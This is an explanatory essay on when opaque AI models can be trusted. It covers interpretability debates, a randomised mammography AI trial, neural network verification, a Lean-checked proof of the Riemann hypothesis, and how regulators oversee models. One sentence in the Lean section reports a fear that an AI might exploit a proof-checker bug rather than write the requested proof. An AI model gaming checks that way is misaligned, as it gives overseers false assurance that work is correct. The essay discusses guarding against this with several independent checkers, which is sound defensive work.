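The aspirin example comes from the philosopher Alex John London, who defended the use of opaque AI in medicine in a 2019 essay. He points out that medical explanations are often wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, and it took a series of trials to show that they were wrong. Drug developers usually have a theory of why a drug should work, yet about half of the drugs that reach the final stage of testing fail. London concludes that where doctors know little about causes, careful testing deserves more trust than a plausible explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" if it reduces accuracy.

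But he does not think a good test score is enough. He would limit each system to the decisions people have tested it for, and would have trials compare it with ordinary care before hospitals adopt it.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) give a more general account, which they call computational reliabilism. Suppose a program calculates chemotherapy doses. On this account, staff have good reason to believe its next answer if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of this can come from comparing the program's output with known solutions and experimental data, checking that its results are not artefacts of the model, looking at its past successes and failures, and asking experts.

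Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot replace such evidence. If a second program produces a heat map of what the first one used, people need a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a good objection to surrogates and saliency maps. It has less force against a readable model like the additive one for pneumonia, which needs no second program because the curves that doctors read are the model itself. Durán and Jongsma are also not entirely consistent about transparency. They say computational reliabilism does not require it, but in one passage they call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

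A harder problem is that a process is reliable only under certain conditions. Durán and Jongsma mention that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. In the loan example, the branch rule had a good record until the branches closed. To rely on a record when conditions change, people need a reason to think the new conditions are similar to the old ones in the ways that matter to the rule.

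Even a reliable output does not determine what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. One doctor may put safety first by giving antibiotics at once, and another by waiting for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects. Durán and Jongsma therefore treat justified belief in an output as necessary but not sufficient for acting on it. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, the first being this gap between believing an output and knowing how to act on it.

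### The case for readable rules

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people often don't have to give up accuracy to get a readable rule. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 facts about a person, and the formula is a trade secret. A program called CORELS searched data from Broward County, Florida, and returned this rule:

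1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Florida data, the two methods had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. CORELS finds short rules by minimising

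(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of if-then rules).

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must correct at least 10 more cases in every 1,000 to be worth including. CORELS can also prove that no other list of this kind has a better total, which took less than a minute on the Florida data.

A short rule leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff enter each fact wrongly 1% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake among 130 facts is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. With three facts it is about 3%. Most mistakes may not change the result, but Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS have sometimes determined decisions about bail. She also points out that COMPAS leaves out how serious the current crime is. A judge who could read the formula would see this and could allow for it.

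But COMPAS is weak evidence about learned rules, because experts designed it. Rudin notes that it would probably be readable if the company published it. The comparison suggests that COMPAS was no more accurate for being secret and using 130 facts, but it can't rule out that a neural network would have done better.

Rudin's experience of predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid is more relevant. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped the team correct the data and find false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. The pneumonia models also support her view, since the additive model was about as accurate as the more complex ones. In both cases, the data consisted largely of facts people already understood, such as a patient's age. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has major advantages with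 images, but she thinks designers can make some image models partly readable without losing accuracy.

Rudin is much more critical of explaining an opaque model afterwards. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, she argues, people could use the explanation and discard the model. If it matches 90% of the time, they cannot know whether it is right about a given case. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can approximate one that does not. Her reply does not establish that COMPAS ignores race, which is hard to check while the formula is secret.

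An imperfect explanation can still expose a fault. Rudin says that even an explanation added afterwards would have revealed that one network relied on the word "portable" on X-rays. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) also defends such methods as useful in practice for scientific work, but acknowledges that recent studies have found limitations in them.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid opaque models when an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which anyone deploying an opaque model must prove that no readable model has similar accuracy. That would rule out almost all opaque models in such decisions, partly because failing to find a readable model does not prove that none exists. Rudin also makes a weaker proposal, which would require organisations introducing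 opaque models to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. This would be easier to enforce, and it would make organisations try readable methods.

### Understanding as a means to something else

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination or justifying a decision. They may be able to achieve those goals without interpreting the algorithm. In the dispute over COMPAS and race, for example, an auditor can check whether the score wrongly marks one group as dangerous more often than another by counting the errors in each group, without reading the formula.

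Krishnan also distinguishes explaining what caused an output from justifying it. Pedeferri's summary of her paper (2021) quotes her comparison with someone who is asked for their reasons and describes how their neurons are firing. Similarly, a complete trace of a network could leave a rejected loan applicant unable to tell whether the decision was reasonable.

Krishnan's argument works best when people can directly measure what they care about. The bank in the loan example could not, so it needed to know that its rule depended on where the application was made. It could have learned this without a readable model, by changing the inputs, but it would still have been learning about the rule. Bank regulators ask for evidence that a model is conceptually sound as well as for good results. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning interpretability, and the loan example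 suggests why interpretability remains useful.

### What a drug trial measures

*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes the reasoning of London, and of Durán and Jongsma, as a consistency argument that AI models should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. If doctors may prescribe lithium without knowing why it steadies mood, they may also use an opaque model. But by the same standard, a test on held-out data is not enough evidence.

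In a randomised drug trial, chance determines who gets the drug, so the groups should otherwise be similar on average. Researchers can then estimate

effect of use = (average outcome with the treatment) − (average outcome without it).

The asthma rule could pass a held-out test and still cause deaths if a hospital acted on it, because the test doesn't change the care anyone receives.

The results of a trial of an AI system also depend on how people react to the system. Some of London's critics have used this point to argue against him. If doctors misread or distrust an opaque model, a less accurate model that they can question might lead to better health. A trial could compare the two, but their accuracy scores could not show which is better for patients.

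Studying a system in ordinary use may not solve the problem either. In a German study of 463,094 women, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists chose whether to use AI, so the mammograms they read with it may have differed from the others. Randomised trials avoid this problem, but few medical AI systems have been tested in one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, finds that the evidence that AI helps clinicians detect disease is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy, both of which have had randomised trials.

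### A randomised trial of breast screening

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, an AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas. The system was version 1.7.0 of a commercial program called Transpara, according to *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026).

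The researchers then followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the raw numbers:

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
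| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer received a negative result. An earlier analysis found that AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

ecancer reports that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%, but the difference between 82 and 93 could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial's main aim was to establish that AI support was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it succeeded because 1.18 is below 1.20.

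The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its share would still have been 78.4% (338 out of 431). Finding more cancers helps only if some of them would otherwise have done harm. Encouragingly, the improvement appeared in invasive cancers and not in those that had yet to spread into surrounding tissue, but only longer follow-up can show whether fewer women die.

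The trial is good evidence for London's view. The clinics could learn that screening with Transpara worked at least as well as their usual method without an account of which features the program used. However, the trial also tested how radiologists responded to the program, and at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the Swedish results provide little evidence about screening without a radiologist. In a 2025 review of the medical debate, Blackman considers the case against black boxes compelling when they act autonomously, but not for all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

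### Other hospitals and later versions

Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), says the trial's results may not apply elsewhere. Among other reasons, he notes that the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, that its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and that the researchers did not collect data on ethnicity.

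Another AI system shows how a change of setting can matter. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google system on 115,973 past British screenings, where it found more cancers than the first human reader. They then ran it at 12 London sites without letting it affect care. At the two services that ran these sites, it initially flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall for further tests, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The system still ranked women well by risk, but the researchers had based its threshold on mammograms from 2016. After they reset the threshold, the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

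A drug's chemical formula normally stays the same after a trial, but software changes. A newer version of Transpara, 2.1, became available for clinical use in December 2024, more than a year before Gommers and colleagues published their results. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 117,709 past Norwegian examinations. Version 1.7 gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and version 2.1 to 93.5%. Among 200 interval cancers, the number with the highest score went from 90 to 89, but 24 cancers lost that score and 23 gained it. The update looks like an improvement overall, though not for every woman. Because the test used old images, it can't establish what would happen if version 2.1 replaced 1.7 in the Swedish clinics.

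An AI system's inputs can change even when the system itself stays the same. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which an AI system began recalling about four times as many cases after an upgrade to the image-processing software. The upgrade changed the sharpness of the images in a way people could hardly see. The audit itself, which covered 498 British mammography systems, found two to seven versions of the workstation software in use for each model of machine, as well as many different image settings.

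Nobody could run a large trial for every combination, so understanding a rule has a practical use that London tends to underrate. If the hospitals had known that their AI was sensitive to sharpness, they could have checked its threshold before the upgrade. Without that knowledge, a hospital can still repeat its checks after every change, but it has to check harmless updates as carefully as dangerous ones.

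Monitoring can catch some problems quickly. Kelly and colleagues noticed the high recall rates within about two weeks. Missed cancers take much longer to appear, and the Swedish team needed two years of follow-up to count them. A good record is also weak evidence against rare failures. If a kind of failure never occurs in n independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. For the 53,043 women in the AI group, that is about 1 in 18,000, or up to about 57 failures in a programme that screens a million women.

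## What can be proved about a rule before it is used?

A proof covers every input in a stated range, including those nobody has tried, so it can exclude a failure that happens once in 20,000 cases, which a trial of 53,043 women cannot. But a proof excludes only failures that somebody has described exactly. Researchers have produced such proofs for fairly small neural networks and for programs that restrict what a learned rule can do. In mathematics, where people can often state exactly what they want, computers have checked AI-written proofs that are millions of lines long.

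### Bounding a network's output

Suppose a lender's tiny network takes a customer's income a and debt b, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculates a score

y = 2 · max(0, a − b).

The function max(0, x) turns a negative number into 0 and leaves any other number alone. Many real networks apply it at almost every unit. The lender wants to prove that y is at most 1.1 for every customer with an income from 0.4 to 0.6 and a debt from 0.1 to 0.3. A verifier, a program that looks for such proofs, can work out the lowest and highest value that each step can produce:

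1. The difference a − b is lowest at 0.4 − 0.3 and highest at 0.6 − 0.1, so it lies between 0.1 and 0.5.
2. Neither figure is negative, so max(0, a − b) also lies between 0.1 and 0.5.
3. Doubling this puts y between 0.2 and 1.0.

Since 1.0 is less than 1.1, the property holds for the whole range. If the lender had asked for a limit of 0.9, the verifier could have returned a counterexample, such as a customer with an income of 0.6 and a debt of 0.1, who gets a score of 1.0.

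Bounds calculated in this way can be much too wide. Consider

z = max(0, x) − max(0, x),

where x runs from 0 to 1. The answer is always 0. But each term can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and a verifier that treats them separately can conclude only that z lies between −1 and 1. It would fail to prove that z is at most 0.5.

Splitting the range of x into two halves solves this. For x from 0 to 0.5, each term lies between 0 and 0.5, so z is at most 0.5. For x from 0.5 to 1, each term lies between 0.5 and 1, so z is also at most 0.5. The two halves cover every x, which completes the proof.

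Better verifiers carry formulas as well as numbers from step to step. For x between 0 and 1, both terms equal x, and x − x is 0 without any splitting. If x can be either negative or positive, no single straight line fits max(0, x), because its graph bends at 0. A verifier can enclose the bend between two lines, which loosens the bound, or treat negative and positive x as separate cases. If every unit needed two cases, a network with 300 units would have 2^300 of them, or about 2 × 10^90. Verifiers therefore use a method called branch and bound, which splits only where the bound is still too loose and drops a case as soon as its bound is tight enough to decide it.

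### Which networks verifiers can handle

In an early success in 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The system has 45 networks, each with 300 units in six layers. Each network takes five numbers describing the situation and scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. A property might require that a network never advise flying straight on when another aircraft is close ahead. Their checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

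The same networks are now an easy test for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 186 pairs of a network and a property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each pair. Three tools settled all 186, proving the property for 139 pairs and finding counterexamples for the other 47.

The largest network in the competition classifies photographs and has 138 million parameters (its weights and similar numbers). Some of the properties to be proved for this network involve changing a single pixel and others involve changing all 150,528 input values, so size is a poor guide to difficulty. The competition also included two vision transformers, which share their basic design with most language models. The researchers who submitted them shrank them to fewer than 80,000 parameters each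 to make verification feasible.

For images, a proof usually starts from one picture and covers only small changes to it. One network in the competition, which its developers trained to be easier to verify, classifies 83.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, a verifier proved that the answer stays correct if every colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. It ran out of time on another 6.6%, with 1,000 seconds allowed per picture. For about 11%, the network classifies the original picture correctly, but a change this small can make it wrong. A similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps classified only 57.2% of ordinary pictures correctly, and the verifier could complete the proof for 35.5%.

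Proofs about language models are even harder. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes checks on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. The researchers tried to show that the model's next token stays the same when the numbers that represent a text change very slightly. At one size of change, they succeeded for 20 of 50 samples. Their method multiplies an estimated margin of error by 2, because it had wrongly approved some cases with a smaller multiplier. They found no errors with the larger one, but they checked only by sampling, so the result is weaker than a proof.

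Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. Eight tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and an unfinished tool did so 955 times, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug. Researchers built the runner-up in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, and it has no recorded errors. To catch mistakes, the organisers include networks for which they already know the right answers. In the longer term, they want each tool to output a proof that other programs can check.

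Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. In the lender's example, the exact maximum is 1.0, but a computer might return 1.0000001. That would exceed a limit of exactly 1.0, though not a limit of 1.1.

Some useful properties compare two inputs. The bank wanted to be sure that a higher income would never turn an acceptance into a refusal, so a verifier has to compare the same network's outputs for two customers. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's standard language for properties could not express such comparisons directly until a new version came out in 2026.

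### Restricting what a rule can do

Engineers can avoid analysing a complicated rule if they give it so little power that it cannot break the most important requirements. Ojaghi, Vilalta and Muñoz (2026) apply this idea to telecommunications networks in *From Intents to Algorithms*. Each request specifies the capacity needed between two points, a maximum delay and a priority. When there isn't enough capacity for every request, the system has to select which ones to accept and which routes they take.

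In this design, a generated rule supplies only two kinds of score. One sets the order in which requests get their turn, and the other sets the order in which to try the routes for each request. Trusted code that people wrote does everything else. It lists the possible routes, discards those that are too slow, and accepts a request on a route only if every link on it satisfies

current load + requested capacity ≤ total capacity.

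Suppose a link can carry 10 units and already carries 7, and two requests need 2 units each. Whichever comes first raises the load to 9. The trusted code keeps the other off this link because it would raise the load to 11. The rule can change which request uses the link, but it cannot overload the link. The same reasoning applies to every later request, since if no link is overloaded before a request, none is overloaded after it. Ojaghi and colleagues can therefore prove that accepted requests always stay within the capacity and delay limits, whatever scores the rule gives.

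The proof assumes that no link is overloaded at the start, that the listed routes are valid and fast enough, and that the trusted code works as described. If the system's figure for a link's current load is out of date, the link may still overflow.

The proof also doesn't show that the rule makes good choices. A rule could put emergency calls last without breaking any limit. Ojaghi and colleagues acknowledge that a rule might make poor choices or work badly on unfamiliar networks, so they tested for this. On 150 held-out cases, a rule found by an evolutionary search achieved an average of 95.8% of the best possible total priority. The best rule from a random search with the same budget achieved 95.2%, and a simple rule that serves the highest priority first achieved 94.0%, although the proof applies equally to all three.

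The design allows a language model to write the rule, but the rule tested in the study was only a list of ten numbers, with no language model involved. The study is therefore good evidence for the boundary, but it doesn't show whether language models would find better rules.

Dwivedula and colleagues, whose evaluator had passed caching rules with hidden faults, restrict the language a model may write rules in. Their language, Anvil, has no commands for reserving or releasing memory, so a rule cannot release the same memory twice. It also has no unlimited loops and does not let a function call itself, so every rule must finish. Because everything written in Anvil has these properties, nobody needs to prove them again for each new rule. Trusted code keeps the records on each cached item, so a rule can't understate an item's size.

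Restrictions that are too tight leave little to discover. In one experiment, a language model's rule could choose only among eight items that a standard policy had already picked for removal. The best such rule improved on the simplest policy by 0.05% to 7.76%, depending on the workload, compared with 0.04% to 7.53% for the standard policy alone. With Anvil's looser limits, some rules halved the share of requests that the cache could not serve, compared with existing methods.

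### A proof with 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this function is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

and mathematicians extend it to nearly all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, which has important consequences for how the prime numbers are spread out.

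On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude, the company's AI. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Reading it at one line a second without stopping would take more than six months.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. For example, given "n is even" and "if n is even, then n² is even", the kernel accepts "n² is even". It rejects any step that does not follow. The kernel checks a step the same way no matter how an AI found it, so mathematicians do not have to trust the AI or understand its reasoning.

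The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, which human experts check carefully. The statement gives four grounds:

1. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
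2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one stated in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) describes some of these checks. One looked for extra axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Adding the Riemann hypothesis itself as an axiom, for example, would allow a one-line "proof". Alpöge's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker went through the whole proof in 28 minutes and another in just over three, each on a large computer.

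Using several checkers guards against bugs in any one of them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that people found bugs in the Lean kernel and other checkers in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some feared that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for, although Breitner had not seen one do so without being asked. He had just written a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Readers must still trust the standard theory of sets, which that formal proof assumes, but this requires far less trust than 17 million unread lines would.

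### Reading the statement

The checkers establish that the proof proves its formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians intend. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so stating the theorem for "natural numbers" without excluding 0 makes it false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

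People would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement weaker than the intended one is more likely to mislead, because its proof can pass every check. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results. Xena reports that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who heard only that the paper came with Lean code might assume that the code proved the main theorem.

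For the Riemann hypothesis, the formal statement takes up two lines. It asserts that a number s has a real part of 1/2 whenever it meets three conditions:

1. ζ(s) = 0.
2. s is none of −2, −4, −6 and so on.
3. s differs from 1.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines what happens without each condition. Without the second, the statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not 1/2. The third excludes 1, where the zeta function has no value. Every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, however, and Mathlib's construction gives about −0.977 at 1. David Loeffler's first version left this condition out, and two other mathematicians pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, his statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to the real Riemann hypothesis. Because it is not 0, the condition makes no difference.

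Loeffler and Michael Stoll had described their formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), well before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. Alpöge's release also proves related theorems about a larger family of functions, but with its own statements of them. Two of these cover only numbers whose real part is greater than 0. Artificial Wasteland shows that they would be false if they included 0, because some of the functions have zeros there.

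Most readers could easily check a statement this short, provided they trust Mathlib's definitions. Other results are much harder to check. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

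### Uses without a complete specification

Outside mathematics, people often cannot write down everything they want. One set of tests in the verification competition concerns networks that recognise when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is human. Nobody can list every way of asking this, so the researchers took known questions, produced reworded versions of each, and converted every version into 30 numbers, the coordinates of a point in 30-dimensional space. They then drew the smallest box containing all the versions of a question. A verifier can prove that a network gives the right answer for every point in the box, but a new wording may fall outside it, and points inside it need not correspond to any sentence.

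The bank wants to lend to everyone who will repay and to nobody who will default, but no rule based only on income and place of application could do that even for its 200 past customers. More facts about each customer might help, but some people repay or default because of events after the loan. The bank can still prove narrower claims, such as that the place of application never changes a decision, but somebody has to think to include them.

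A hospital could similarly require that asthma never lower a patient's predicted risk of dying from pneumonia, and verify that a model meets this requirement before using it. The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s would have known to ask for that proof. They would have had no reason to ask for one about chest pain or chronic lung disease, because they had missed those patterns.

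## Who has to check a model before it is used?

The pneumonia researchers decided for themselves that their networks were too risky to use on patients. Other teams may be less careful, or may gain from a quick launch, so regulators in some fields ask for a check before a model is used. The checks they ask for depend mostly on the model's purpose. American banks check their own lending models, following guidance that regulators do not enforce. From December 2027, the law will require companies in the European Union to check their lending models, but most can do it themselves. In the United States, a company needs a government agency's permission to sell software for reading mammograms, but the maker of a leading language model can release it without anyone's approval.

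### Lending models in American banks

American banks checked their models with the help of a 2011 document called SR 11-7 until April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2. The new document, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, but not simple arithmetic or fixed rules with no such theory behind them. It would probably cover a rule to lend only to people who apply at a branch if a program learned that rule from past loans, but probably not if a manager simply chose it.

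Both documents centre on "effective challenge". In SR 26-2, this means critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risks and get it changed where necessary. They need to understand the model, be independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the bank to bring about changes. In the loan example, an analyst who sees the problem with the branch rule may keep quiet if the boss is impatient to launch it, and the bank may launch it despite the objections of an analyst who has no influence.

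The people who challenge a model can be the bank's own employees. The regulators care more about how rigorous a review is than about the reviewers' place in the organisation, though they warn that developers and validators may have conflicting incentives. Internal auditors check whether the people responsible for validation are doing it properly, but generally don't repeat the work themselves.

As part of validation, reviewers check whether a model is conceptually sound by examining its design, its assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' tests. For the branch rule, they would ask why the place where someone applies should predict repayment, and whether that reason will still hold next year. Some learned rules have no theory for reviewers to evaluate. The regulators accept that in such cases it may be more practical to measure how interpretable the model is or compare it with other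 models.

Reviewers also carry out outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what happened. Suppose a model predicts that 5% of 2,000 borrowers will default, which would be 100 people, and 160 do. If the defaults are independent of one another, the standard deviation of the number of defaults is

√(2,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 9.7.

The result is about six standard deviations above the prediction, which is too far to be chance if defaults are independent. In a recession they are not, because many people lose their jobs at once, so the reviewers still have to find out whether the model or the economy caused the difference.

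Outcomes analysis would not have helped the bank in the loan example, because the branch rule would have left it with no new loans to analyse. The guidance also recommends continuing to monitor whether changes in products, clients or market conditions affect a model. Someone doing this well would ask how the branch closures would affect the rule before the first online-only application arrives.

Validation generally comes before a model's first use. The regulators allow exceptions, such as for an urgent business need, but then advise the bank to explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and to restrict its use or watch it more closely. SR 11-7 called for banks to review every model at least once a year, while SR 26-2 lets the frequency depend on the model. The same principles apply to a model bought from another company, even if the seller keeps the code and data secret.

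A bank may face no consequences for ignoring SR 26-2, which states that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor control of models leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely, but the model may already have caused harm by then.

SR 26-2 also leaves out generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The regulators say in a footnote that both are new and changing quickly, and that a bank's existing risk management should guide how it controls them. A bank therefore has detailed advice on checking a network it trains on past loans, but must work out most of the checks itself if it uses a language model to read loan applications.

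### High-risk systems in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the strictest checks apply only to systems classed as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as credit scoring that could lead to someone being denied a loan, software that sorts job applications, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. Every high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market or into use. Under Article 43, who carries out the assessment depends on the type of system.

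| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring, hiring, exam marking and most other listed uses | The maker |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, if the maker has fully applied official standards | The maker or an outside body, as the maker prefers |
| Biometric systems in other cases | An outside body |
| AI in products that certain other EU laws cover, such as medical devices | Whoever must assess the product under those laws, often an outside body |

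A national authority approves the outside bodies, called notified bodies, for this work. For biometric systems that police or immigration authorities will use, a public authority does the work instead.

A maker that assesses its own system checks its quality management, technical documentation and development process. The requirements cover data quality, risk management, human oversight, accuracy, and resistance to errors and attacks. The maker then signs a declaration that the system complies and keeps the documentation for national authorities to inspect. A notified body can also examine the training and test data, run its own tests if the maker's are not convincing and, as a last resort, get access to the trained model.

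The Act lets a lender assess its own credit-scoring model alone, even though the model can change the course of someone's life. According to the Act's introduction, lawmakers limited the role of outside certifiers, at least at first, because existing certifiers have experience with product safety, which involves different kinds of risk. That worry is reasonable, since a certifier who knows lifts and toys may not know how to judge the branch rule. But under self-assessment, the people checking the model may want it approved, and the Act does not require them to have anything like the standing that SR 26-2 recommends for a bank's challengers.

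These requirements are not yet fully in force. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the rules for credit scoring and other listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, a listed system on the market by 2 December 2027 will have to comply only if its maker substantially modifies it after that date. A company that starts selling a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore avoid the assessment as long as it doesn't substantially modify the system. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not they are modified.

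A lack of standards was one reason for the delay. A system that conforms to an official European standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Until they finish, makers of biometric systems will find it hard to qualify for self-assessment, and other makers will have to judge for themselves what the Act means by an appropriate level of accuracy.

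If a system breaks the rules, national authorities can order its maker to correct it or take it off the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. A substantial change to a system requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the maker planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial.

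### Medical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software that detects disease. It has three main routes, and a device's risk and novelty determine which one applies:

- **510(k) clearance:** the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market.
- **De Novo:** the FDA evaluates a new kind of device with low to moderate risk, which later devices can then use for comparison.
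- **Premarket approval:** a company with a high-risk device has to provide reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

Nearly all AI devices have used the 510(k) route. It saves companies from proving the same things repeatedly, but small losses in performance can add up when each device is compared with the one before it. Suppose each new program for reading X-rays is allowed to find up to one percentage point fewer cancers than the program it is compared with, because a difference that small could be due to chance. If ten companies each use the previous company's program for comparison, the tenth program could find ten points fewer than the original, even though every program passed its comparison. The FDA can ask for more evidence to guard against this weakness, so such a decline won't necessarily happen.

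Under a 2016 law, software that advises clinicians can be exempt from the FDA's device rules, and so from FDA review, if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations, among other conditions. This gives companies a legal reason to build readable models, separate from Rudin's arguments about accuracy. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a program like Transpara needs FDA review even if clinicians can see the basis for its results.

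The public evidence for many medical AI devices has been limited. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, Eric Wu and colleagues (2021) examined the FDA's summaries for 130 devices authorised from 2015 to 2020. Companies had tested 126 of them only on data that hospitals had already collected. The summaries for 93 devices reported no test at more than one site. In *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) examined summaries for 692 devices. Only 46.1% gave detailed results of performance studies, and 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests.

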